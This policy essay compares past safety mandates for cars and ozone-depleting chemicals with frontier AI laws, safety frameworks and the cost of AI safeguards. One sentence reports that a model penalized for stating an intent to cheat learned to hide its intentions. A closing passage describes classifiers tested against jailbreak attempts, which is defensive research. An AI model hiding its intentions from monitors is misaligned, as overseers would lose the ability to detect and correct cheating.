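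In May 2024 NHTSA required automatic braking, which nearly every new car already had in some form, and set performance standards well beyond what carmakers had promised. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the rule would cost $354 million a year, save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries. Because the equipment was already so common, a rule that only required it would have been credited with almost none of these benefits, and most of the lives saved would have to come from making it work better.

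The carmakers' trade association sued in January 2025, arguing that available technology could not practically meet the standard. Mashaw and Harfst had found no lawsuits of this kind in the thirty years to 2015. The court put the case on hold in February while the new administration reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", Land Line's *NHTSA* reports. The agency cited tests in which the systems on 2025 models performed poorly at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. At the start of December it was still a proposal, so the 2029 deadline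 stood.

If carmakers could have met the standard on time, two model years without the better systems would lead to about 720 more deaths while those cars are on the road. The number would be smaller if some carmakers improved their systems anyway.

| | Stability control | Backup camera | Automatic emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of new vehicles before the rule** | 29% of 2006 models | 46% of 2014 models, as standard | At least 95% at each of 20 carmakers in 2023 |
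| **Expected share without the rule** | 71% of 2011 models | 73% in 2018 | Nearly all, but with weaker performance |
| **Yearly cost of the rule** | $985 million | $546–620 million | $354 million |
| **Lives a year credited to the rule** | 1,547–2,534 | 13–15 | At least 360 |
| **First American sale to full requirement** | 13 years | About 16 years | About 23 years, or 25 under the proposal |

Regulators who codify industry practice also have to decide which practice to codify. In 2002 NHTSA let carmakers choose, for the first three years, between two systems that warn of an underinflated tyre. One used a sensor in each tyre, while the other worked through the antilock brakes, cost less and missed about half of all cases. White House officials had pressed for the cheaper option, but a court struck it down in 2003 because the system missed too many cases to meet the requirement Congress had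 set.

### What the frontier AI laws add

Leading AI developers published safety frameworks before any law required them. A framework describes which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what safeguards it applies if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

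*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares six state bills with the EU's code of practice and two sets of industry proposals. All nine ask developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. The state bills that stayed close to industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. NHTSA's rules had followed the same pattern, except that courts stopped the most demanding car rules, while a governor's veto and industry pressure stopped the AI bills.

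California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent compliance audits from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam.

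The EU's code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. It covers more models than the state laws and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation. The table separates what these texts add from what leading developers already did.

| Clause | Leading developers' earlier practice | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | Published by choice | A legal duty to have one and follow it |
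| **Report on each new model** | Usually published | A legal duty in California |
| **Serious incidents** | Disclosed when the company chose | Reports to government, within 72 hours in New York |
| **Risks from models used inside the company** | Little regular disclosure | Regular summaries to the state in California |
| **Whistleblowers** | Company policy | Legal protection in California and Illinois |
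| **Outside checks** | Some testing by invited experts | Yearly compliance audits in Illinois |
| **Halting a model that is too risky** | Promised at Seoul | A commitment in the EU code, on the developer's own criteria |

The reporting duties and the Illinois audits are the clearest additions, because no developer had bound itself to them in this way. Legislators in California and New York also considered mandatory outside checks but removed them before their bills became law. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and CSIS found no such requirement in the later bills from California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

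### Laggards and retreat

The framework clause seems to be the part of SB 53 that changes the least, since leading developers already had the document it requires, but it has more effect on companies that lag behind. Elon Musk's company xAI signed the Seoul commitments, which called for a published framework by February 2025, but had only a draft by then and finished it in August. Under SB 53, a delay like that could bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

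But SB 53 requires much less of lagging companies than the stability control rule did. That rule defined the system and set a driving test that 98 per cent of existing systems could already pass, so the last carmakers to comply had to match the others. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own risk thresholds and safeguards, so a lagging developer can comply by writing a weak framework and following it.

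The other argument for codifying existing practice is that it stops companies from abandoning it. This matters little for cars, because once a carmaker has designed stability control into a model and buyers expect it, the carmaker has little reason to remove it. But an AI developer can drop a safety commitment by editing a document, and competition may give it a reason to do so.

NHTSA could safely assume that adoption of stability control would hold steady or rise without a rule, but a regulator of AI can't assume the same about safeguards, because competition may lead companies to drop them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of frontier models have some safeguard today and that competition would reduce the share to 50 per cent without a rule. Requiring the safeguard everywhere would then raise the share by 50 percentage points, although a comparison with today's share would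 show a gain of only 20.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

In its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe. The new version also added regular public reports on risk.

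SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks and did nothing to prevent the change. It requires a framework but not a pledge to pause. Anthropic had also published a separate document to comply with SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Even if the pledge had been in that compliance document, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

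So codification failed this test, but only because legislators wrote the document into law without the pledge to halt. A clause requiring every large developer to halt under the same conditions would have stayed in force after Anthropic changed its mind. It would also have addressed part of Anthropic's argument, since competitors covered by the law would have had to stop too.

Legislators had a better chance to write such a clause before 2026. After the Seoul summit, they could have presented it as holding companies to their own promises. However, a promise to halt is weaker evidence than a device already on sale, because it demands little of the company until it has to halt. Carmakers more or less kept their 2016 promise on automatic braking, but that promise never required any of them to stop selling cars while rivals continued.

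The EU code comes closest to such a clause. Developers that sign it, as Anthropic did in 2025, agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. But they set the criteria themselves, so a company under competitive pressure can probably loosen them.

A stricter law could forbid developers to weaken any published safeguard without a regulator's consent. That would prevent further retreats, but it would most burden the developers that had promised most, and others would learn to promise less. New Jersey's smart-gun law created a similar problem by making the first sale of a safer product trigger a restriction. A common minimum based on what the most careful developers do now would avoid this problem, because no company could reduce its duties by making vague promises.

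## Forcing substitutes and tightening in stages: ozone-depleting chemicals

Governments can set a low common minimum and raise it later. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, they agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, in half by 1998. Industry did not yet have proven replacements for many uses. Five years later, governments agreed that industrial countries would stop producing CFCs by 1996, and most did.

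### What CFCs did and how they destroy ozone

CFCs are small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists at General Motors invented them in the 1920s as refrigerants, and DuPont became the largest producer. They do not burn, are barely toxic and were cheap to make, so companies found many other uses for them.

They are also so stable that almost nothing near the ground breaks them down. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone in two steps:

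Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, like the platinum in a catalytic converter, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

Each use of CFCs relied on different properties. A propellant mainly has to push a product out of a can, so a flammable gas will often work. A refrigerant has to evaporate and condense at the right temperatures and remain compatible with the compressor's oil and seals for years.

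| Use | What the CFC did | Main replacements |
|---|---|---|
| **Aerosols** | Pushed the product out | Hydrocarbons such as butane; pump sprays |
| **Electronics** | Washed solder residue off circuit boards | Water-based cleaners; soldering that needs no cleaning |
| **Refrigerators and air conditioners** | Carried heat from inside to outside | Related chemicals with less chlorine or none; hydrocarbons |
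| **Foams** | Formed the bubbles and helped them insulate | Related chemicals; hydrocarbons |

### From the first warning to the treaty

DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment", while lobbying against restrictions. Consumers and large buyers acted before the government did, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols. Spray makers could switch cheaply because they had good alternatives. But *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the ban left American CFC producers with too many factories and caused them to lose about 20 per cent of the world market. European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays.

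The remaining uses looked much harder. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitute research in the late 1970s. The company concluded that several related chemicals could work in principle, but that they would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten more years of research, according to a reply in Grist (2011) by Edward Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations. Two outside studies in 1979 relied heavily on industry's knowledge. One estimated that American CFC use could be cut by at most 25 per cent at any price, and the other by at most 50 per cent, according to *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* in Issues in Science and Technology.

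In 1980 the EPA proposed wider restrictions, but the Reagan administration had little interest in them, and new scientific reports lowered the predicted ozone loss to 2–4 per cent. DuPont and the other producers stopped their substitute research.

In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tried. One of them believed that strict American rules were coming unless the industry acted. In September 1986, DuPont publicly supported a worldwide limit on emissions. It said substitutes could be on sale in volume in roughly five years, but that companies lacked enough market or regulatory incentive to develop them.

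The Montreal Protocol followed a year later. It froze industrial countries' CFC use at the 1986 level from 1989, then required cuts of 20 per cent from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and gave poorer countries more time.

The limits applied to the combined total of five CFCs, with each tonne weighted by how much ozone it destroys. Suppose a country used 100 tonnes of CFC-12, with a weight of 1, and 100 tonnes of CFC-113, with a weight of 0.8. Its weighted total was 180, which it had to halve to 90. It could cut all its CFC-113 and 10 tonnes of CFC-12, or keep all its CFC-113 and cut 90 tonnes of CFC-12. This was a performance standard for a whole country, and it let companies start wherever substitutes arrived first.

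### How the limits tightened

The negotiators expected to revise these numbers. The protocol required a scientific and technical review at least every four years from 1990. A two-thirds majority could then tighten the limits on a chemical already on the list, and the new limits bound every party without further ratification. Adding a new chemical required a formal amendment, which each country had to ratify.

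| Agreement | Cuts in CFC use from the 1986 level, industrial countries |
|---|---|
| **Montreal, 1987** | 20% from 1993, 50% from 1998 |
| **London, 1990** | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| **Copenhagen, 1992** | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 |

Expert panels supplied much of the evidence for these steps. The technology panel, set up in 1988, had a separate working group for each main use, such as solvents or refrigerants. Most members came from companies that used CFCs. The organisers excluded CFC producers until 1990 because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction.

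Companies sent good engineers to the panel because the 50 per cent cut was already agreed and they needed help meeting it. The panel protected them from antitrust law, so competitors could compare solutions. American carmakers had no such protection in the early 1970s, when a consent decree stopped them from sharing research on exhaust controls. The organisers also brought together experts who understood the same technology but had different commercial interests, so that they would challenge each other's exaggerations. Parson thinks this worked only because the threat of regulation was real. Where companies believed they could block further limits, they sent weaker people and the reports were poor.

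In 1989 the panel concluded that the world could cut the five CFCs by more than 95 per cent by 2000. A year later, governments agreed in London to end them by that date. In 1991 the panel reported that nearly all use could end between 1995 and 1997, and governments meeting in Copenhagen chose 1996. UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, the current rules for the panel's successor, forbid it to recommend policy, so the experts judge what is feasible and governments decide what to require.

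The electronics industry shows why the estimates kept changing. Companies had insisted they could not clean circuit boards without CFC-113, and the American military's specifications called for it. In 1988 AT&T and a small company, Petroferm, announced a cleaner made from natural ingredients. Other manufacturers changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. World use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. The refrigeration industry was much slower to switch, and its use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose until about 1990.

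The parties also agreed on an exemption for essential uses. After 1996 a country could ask to keep making CFCs for a use that was necessary for health or safety, or critical to society, if no acceptable alternative existed. The best-known example was asthma inhalers, which had to deliver an exact dose and needed new medical approval for any change of propellant. The exemption kept one difficult product from delaying the deadline for everything else.

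Equipment already in use also made it harder to stop producing CFCs. In 1993, when DuPont was about to end production a year early, American carmakers warned that 140 million cars still needed CFCs for their air conditioning. The government asked DuPont to continue for another year.

### Did DuPont want the limits?

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont supported limits on CFCs largely because it expected to profit from them. Ordinary CFCs had earned little since the aerosol ban, and DuPont had to give large customers heavy discounts. The company projected that substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill and money to make them. But customers would not switch while CFCs remained on sale. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman in the late 1980s, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". A treaty could create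 a market for the substitutes, and it would also bind European producers.

Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, later gave a similar explanation. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes him as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". He said this about twenty years afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what executives thought in 1986. DuPont's official account, given in testimony in 2007, is that it decided to phase out CFCs because of the science.

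Some people go further and claim that DuPont already had a secret breakthrough. Parson traces this story to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival. He doesn't name the article, but his description fits one that Maxwell wrote with Sanford Weiner. In 1997 Maxwell and Briscoe claimed only that DuPont had identified promising chemicals and made limited progress.

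The record mostly supports Parson on this point. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont had identified HFC-134a, later the main replacement in refrigerators and car air conditioners, by 1976, and patented a way to make it in 1980. But in 1988 the trade press did not expect commercial production before 1993. At an EPA workshop in 1986 DuPont repeated its 1979 findings, because it had done no research since. American producers had endorsed only something like a freeze, and they protested against the 50 per cent cut until early 1988.

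DuPont changed its position again in March 1988, when an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. According to Parson, the important technical advances came after that.

Patent data fit this timing. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared the number of American patents that mentioned any of 14 likely CFC substitutes with the number on other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, or by about 135 per cent under a second statistical method. The rise was gradual and became statistically significant only in 1989. This suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions, which they should have rushed to patent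 as soon as the treaty was signed.

The study cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from that of the alarming science of 1988, which came at almost the same time. It is also weak evidence about DuPont's motives, since a company hoping to profit from limits would have increased its research after 1987 too. The two readings mostly explain different things. Expected profit helps explain why the largest producer stopped fighting all limits, and the prospect of limits explains why companies turned known chemicals into usable products. The expected profit also depended on the limits, because without them there would have been no market for the substitutes.

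DuPont's profits were also less certain than the first reading suggests. The electronics industry abandoned CFC-113 without buying DuPont's replacement, and Congress taxed the extra profit from scarce CFCs. By January 1990 the company was warning, according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site, that a phase-out by mid-1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", but governments chose an even earlier date.

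### Why a modest first step could lead to a ban

The economist Scott Barrett has shown theoretically that countries tend to sign environmental agreements when cooperating costs little compared with the benefit. On that view, the Montreal Protocol may have achieved little beyond what governments would have done anyway. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, notes that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone. Yet Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, also credits the protocol's success to credible sanctions and enforcement.

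Dugoua reconciles the theory with her results by treating the cost as changed by the first agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ending each half of CFC use is worth 100 to governments. They expect ending the first half to cost 40 and ending the second, which has no good substitutes, to cost 260. If the only options were a complete ban and nothing, they would choose nothing, because the ban would cost 300 and bring benefits of 200. But they can agree to end the first half. If this leads to research that lowers the expected cost of ending the second half to 60, they can then agree to end that too.

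A company that expects a stricter limit once it reveals a cheap substitute has a reason to hide the substitute. CFC producers could not easily hide one, because a competitor might patent the same substitute first. Their customers also had no reason to protect CFC sales.

Falkner objects to calling the protocol technology-forcing because he thinks companies directed the technology and governments often set limits to match what companies had chosen to develop. He is right that the same treaty produced very different results in electronics and refrigeration. But a performance standard leaves the choice of technology to companies, so these differences don't show that companies would have replaced the chemicals without one. His evidence is stronger on the later limits, where producers used their control of the substitutes to win long deadlines.

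### When the substitutes caused harm

DuPont and other producers first promoted hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which contain hydrogen and mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere. They still destroy some ozone, but the most common one, HCFC-22, does about a twentieth as much damage per tonne as CFC-12. Multinational Monitor (1990) complained that the industry was disguising an ozone-depleting chemical with a new name, since HCFC-22 had previously been called CFC-22. Producers replied that without HCFCs, customers would keep using CFCs for longer. Both arguments had merit, and governments allowed HCFCs for decades before ending their use.

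Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not threaten the ozone layer in this way, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a warms the climate about as much as 1,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A tonne of CFC-12 causes several times more warming than that, so the switch to HFCs helped the climate at first. But warming from HFCs grew as more people bought air conditioners.

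Hydrocarbons were another option for household refrigerators. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators that used them. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90 per cent of the German household market. American safety rules, written to limit the risk of fire, effectively kept them out of the United States.

In October 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and added HFCs to the protocol. The Kigali Amendment requires most industrial countries to cut HFC use by 85 per cent from an agreed baseline by 2036. Most developing countries must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045, and a smaller group that includes India must cut it by 85 per cent by 2047. Countries weight each HFC by its effect on the climate, much as they had weighted CFCs by their effect on ozone.

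### How scientists found illegal CFC-11

World production of ozone-depleting chemicals fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 23,000 in 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Such figures depend largely on what governments report, but scientists can check them against the air:

new emissions = amount that breaks down + change in the amount in the air

The atmosphere held about 5.2 million tonnes of CFC-11, and roughly 100,000 tonnes broke down each year. If the total fell by only about 40,000 tonnes in a year, about 60,000 tonnes must have been emitted that year. Some of that leaks legally from old foam and refrigerators, but these leaks should shrink over time.

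In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Measurements suggested that the source was in eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheap and worked well. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities raided factories, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

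Atmospheric measurements gave a reliable total for emissions, but they could not show which factory was responsible, and scientists needed about five years to detect and confirm the increase. The protocol's penalties were also a weak deterrent. The World Bank notes that the protocol's procedures concentrate on helping countries return to compliance.

### The AI counterparts

Frontier AI also has few producers, so they would be easy to identify. But the companies have more at stake than CFC makers did. CFCs brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue in 1987 and only 0.5 per cent of the turnover of Hoechst, the largest German producer. Frontier models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, so these companies could not give up an unsafe way of building them as easily as DuPont gave up CFCs. Google is closer to DuPont's position. Open-weight models would also be harder to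 control than CFCs, because anyone who has downloaded one can go on using it without a supplier, whereas an illegal foam maker needed a steady supply of CFC-11.

Whether a safer kind of AI could do the same job is unclear, and the answer will probably differ by use, as it did for CFCs. A narrower model might be enough for a company that sorts invoices, just as electronics makers managed without a cleaning solvent, but it might not be enough for a company that searches software for security flaws. A technical panel for AI could therefore have a working group for each major use. Many of the panel's members could come from business customers, who know what they need and have less reason than developers to call a change impossible.

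The biggest difference between the two cases is measurement. Scientists can estimate emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals by sampling the air, but there is no equivalent way to measure how much unsafe AI the world is producing. Regulators would have to rely on incident reports and audits, and the CFC-11 case suggests that self-reported figures can be far from the truth. A single measure can also miss harm that has moved elsewhere, as happened when the limits on ozone depletion did not account for the warming caused by HFCs. Similarly, when OpenAI penalized a model for writing that it intended to cheat, the model learned to hide its intentions. An AI regulator would need to test a new safety method for such side effects before requiring it widely.

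Staged limits would be the easiest feature to copy. A law could cap the share of AI agents' work that runs without an approved monitor, lower the cap on fixed dates and have a panel advise whether to bring those dates forward. Hospitals or emergency services could apply for temporary exemptions, which would expire unless the applicant showed that no monitored system could do the work. The panel would have to review the limits much more often than every four years, because several generations of models can appear in that time.

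## Estimating the cost: past safety mandates and AI alignment taxes

A legislature will want to know the cost before it caps how much AI work can run unmonitored or requires a safer way of building AI. The companies that would have to pay will supply many of the estimates. Cost forecasts for past mandates were more often too high than too low. But a few were far too low, and some were too high only because companies did less than the rule required.

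### Checking forecasts against results

The broadest careful comparison of predicted and actual regulatory costs is *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000). It covers 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, for which a regulator had forecast the cost and someone had later estimated what companies actually spent. The regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of three.

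In their working paper of the same title, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) broke down the results for 25 rules. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later estimate was within 25 per cent of it, or within the forecast's own margin of error.

| Forecast of | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reduction in pollution or exposure** | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| **Cost per unit of reduction** | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
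| **Total cost** | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The EPA overestimated the cost of each unit of reduction for three rules, underestimated it for four and was about right for four. But its estimates of total cost tended to be too high, as did those of OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, partly because the rules achieved less than expected.

Suppose a regulator expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in all. If only 60 comply, they spend $12 million. The forecast looks 67 per cent too high, even though the estimated cost per factory was right. The public also gets only 60 per cent of the expected benefit. Something like this happened with OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens, where spending fell far short of the forecast mainly because many companies did not fully comply.

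The sample includes only rules that somebody later studied, so it is not random. Eight of the 25 relied on charges or tradeable permits, which few rules do, and regulators overestimated costs for seven of those eight. The comparison also covers only direct spending. In some economic models, the long-run cost of regulation to the whole economy is 30 to 50 per cent above direct spending, though Harrington and colleagues note that nobody has tested such models against real outcomes.

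### What carmakers and regulators predicted

The carmakers' most alarming forecasts in the 1970s were that emissions rules might halt production. In 1970 Lee Iacocca of Ford said the Clean Air bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*. Two years later Ernest Starkman, a General Motors vice president, told Congress that production might stop completely if the company had to put catalytic converters on all its 1975 models. General Motors kept producing cars after it put converters on all those models.

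Forecasts in dollars are harder to check. In 1973 Chrysler warned in a newspaper advertisement that the coming limits could cost a car owner as much as $1,300. *Innovation and Regulation in the Automobile Sector* (Hwang and Peak, 2006), a paper for an environmental group, compares this with an actual cost of $875 to $1,350 in 2002 dollars and concludes that industry forecasts for the 1975 limits were 1.6 to 3.2 times too high.

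That comparison is weaker than it looks. Chrysler's figure, from an advertisement that appears in Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004), *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, covers five years of buying and driving a car, including fuel and maintenance, while the actual cost covers only the equipment. Chrysler was also predicting the cost of meeting the original limits, whereas the actual figure is for 1981 cars, which had six more years of development and had to meet a looser limit on nitrogen oxides. The adjustment for inflation is also doubtful. Hwang and Peak convert Chrysler's $1,300 to $2,770 in 2004 dollars, but general consumer prices roughly quadrupled between 1973 and 2004, which would make it about $5,500.

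Forecasts for the 1981 limits are easier to compare, because they all estimated the extra cost over a 1979 car. In 2002 dollars, the EPA forecast $388, General Motors $529 and Ford $596. When the EPA later checked several forecasts for emission controls, it found that its own were within about 20 per cent of the actual cost, while the carmakers' ranged from 50 per cent too low to 140 per cent too high. The EPA was evaluating its own forecasts, but its findings suggest that carmakers' forecasts were unreliable in both directions.

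The "actual" costs are estimates too, since carmakers keep their real costs secret. Researchers also have to decide how much of a shared part's cost to count. Chen and colleagues cite a study of 1990 cars that estimated emission controls at $627 a car counting only parts that served no other purpose, and $862 including a share of the cost of parts such as fuel injection.

*Comparison of EPA and Other Estimates of Mobile Source Rule Costs* (Anderson and Sherwood, 2002) compares cost forecasts for the rules that followed the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 with changes in vehicle and fuel prices. Forecasts from every source tended to be too high, and the EPA's were the closest. For the exhaust limits that applied fully from 1996, the industry forecast $432 a car and the EPA $150. Carmakers reported a price increase of $88 to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

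A price increase can understate the cost, however, because manufacturers may absorb some of it through lower profits. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that carmakers at first absorbed the whole cost of new emission controls, then passed two-thirds of it on to buyers the following year.

Carmakers made one of the largest forecasting errors over California's low-emission standards of the 1990s. They predicted that one category of cleaner car would cost an extra $1,689. The state regulator forecast the equivalent of $199 and later estimated the actual cost at the equivalent of $168. For a still cleaner category, the regulator's forecast of $312 was slightly below the actual cost of $336.

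### When the regulator guessed too low

NHTSA underestimated the cost of the third brake light, which it required on new cars from the 1986 model year. It expected the light to cost no more than $7.07 a car, while industry estimates ran as high as $17, according to *Motor Vehicle Regulations* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO. Harrington and colleagues mention that the actual cost was about double NHTSA's forecast, so the industry may have been closer. They left this rule out of their sample because it concerned road safety.

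The EPA's cost forecasts were much further off for heavy trucks. The agency tightened exhaust limits in stages for 2004, 2007 and 2010 models. In *A Look Back at EPA's Cost and Other Impact Projections*, a study by a truck dealers' trade group, Calpin and Plaza-Jennings (2012) collected invoices that listed truck makers' surcharges for the new equipment. For the largest 2010 trucks, the surcharges averaged between $7,736 and $9,600, depending on the make, while the EPA had forecast the equivalent of $3,419. Over all three stages, costs rose by more than $21,000 a truck, against a forecast of about $5,000, according to Truckinginfo's *ATD Study EPA Grossly Underestimated Emissions Systems Costs*.

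The dealers stood to gain from a high figure, they used whatever invoices were easy to get, and a surcharge may include some profit. But profit is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, and customers behaved as if the new trucks were worse value. One consultancy estimated that they bought about 104,000 extra trucks in 2005 and 2006 to avoid the 2007 limits, then about 149,000 fewer over the next two years. Businesses might similarly rush to sign long contracts for older AI models before a costly safety rule took effect.

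The catalytic converters of 1975 lowered running costs because they saved fuel. Chen and colleagues report estimates that the average buyer saved a net $65 to $310.

### Costs as a share of the price

NHTSA has also measured how much cost and weight its safety standards add to a car. Its contractors buy the parts, take them apart, weigh them and work out what the materials and labour would cost. Tarbet (2004) used these studies in *Cost and Weight Added by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* to calculate that all the standards since 1968 had added $839 and 125 pounds to the average 2001 car. These totals include equipment that carmakers might have fitted without a rule.

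| Requirement | Cost per vehicle | Rough share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| **Emission controls on 1981 cars** | $875–1,350 (2002 dollars) | 5–10% |
| **The 90 per cent emission cut, EPA estimate of 1990** | $746 | 5% |
| **Federal safety standards, 2001 cars** | $839 (2002 dollars) | 4% |
| **Exhaust limits on heavy trucks, 2004–2010** | More than $21,000 | 20% |

The share for 1981 cars depends on the inflation adjustment, and the share for trucks assumes a price of about $110,000. Averages also hide differences between buyers. The $839 is 4 per cent of the price of a $21,000 car but would be 8 per cent of the price of a $10,500 one. In *Regulating Automobiles*, Haight and Thieme (2013) similarly expect environmental mandates to burden low-income buyers most.

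### Why the forecasts were wrong

Innovation is the best-known reason that forecasts exceed actual costs. A regulator usually has to show that companies can comply, so it calculates the cost of a method that already exists. Companies then look for a cheaper one. When the American government limited a toxic chemical, hexachlorobenzene, in beef, it expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. The farmers found ways to reduce the contamination and had to destroy only three. The EPA now warns in its power-plant forecasts that it cannot predict every method companies will invent, though Legal Planet's *(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) adds that supply problems can push costs above the forecast.

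Harrington and colleagues point out that a low final cost does not prove the first forecast wrong. If protests delay a rule for several years, engineers use the time to find cheaper methods, so the forecast might have been right for the original deadline.

Companies also exaggerate the cost, since a high estimate may weaken or delay the rule. This can affect official forecasts because regulators get much of their data from the industry. But a high forecast may be honest, since a company that has not yet worked seriously on compliance may not know how cheap it could be.

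Cost estimates can also be wrong because regulators misjudge how much pollution a rule will have to remove. The EPA's forecasts for sulphur dioxide from power stations missed about two million tons of cuts that would have happened without the rule, largely because railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to deliver. An AI regulator could similarly overestimate the cost of a mandate by including the full cost of monitors that developers were going to install anyway.

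Harrington and colleagues point out that if new technology makes regulation cheaper than expected, it should do the same for public works, yet governments are notorious for underestimating the cost of their own roads, railways and weapons. This is probably partly because a contractor who supplies an estimate wants the project to go ahead, while a regulated company often wants the rule to fail. So a government should worry about estimates that are too low if it pays developers to install AI safety equipment, and more about estimates that are too high if it requires developers to pay for it.

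### What AI safety methods cost today

The alignment tax has four parts: the cost of running a safety measure, the capability a model loses, the research needed to develop the method, and the delay before release.

Researchers have measured running costs most precisely for classifiers, which are smaller models that screen users' questions and the main model's answers for dangerous content. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested them against 10,000 attempts to trick a Claude model into producing such content. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and blocked an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic.

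In January 2026 another Anthropic team (Cunningham and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers++*) reported a version that needed only about 1 per cent more computing and refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. A first check that needs little computing reads signals from inside the main model, and only suspicious exchanges go to a classifier that needs more. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the extra cost would fall from $237 million to about $10 million, whereas emission controls on cars became only slightly cheaper between 1981 and 1994. But Anthropic was measuring its own product, and these classifiers block only a narrow range of dangerous requests and do not make the model itself better aligned.

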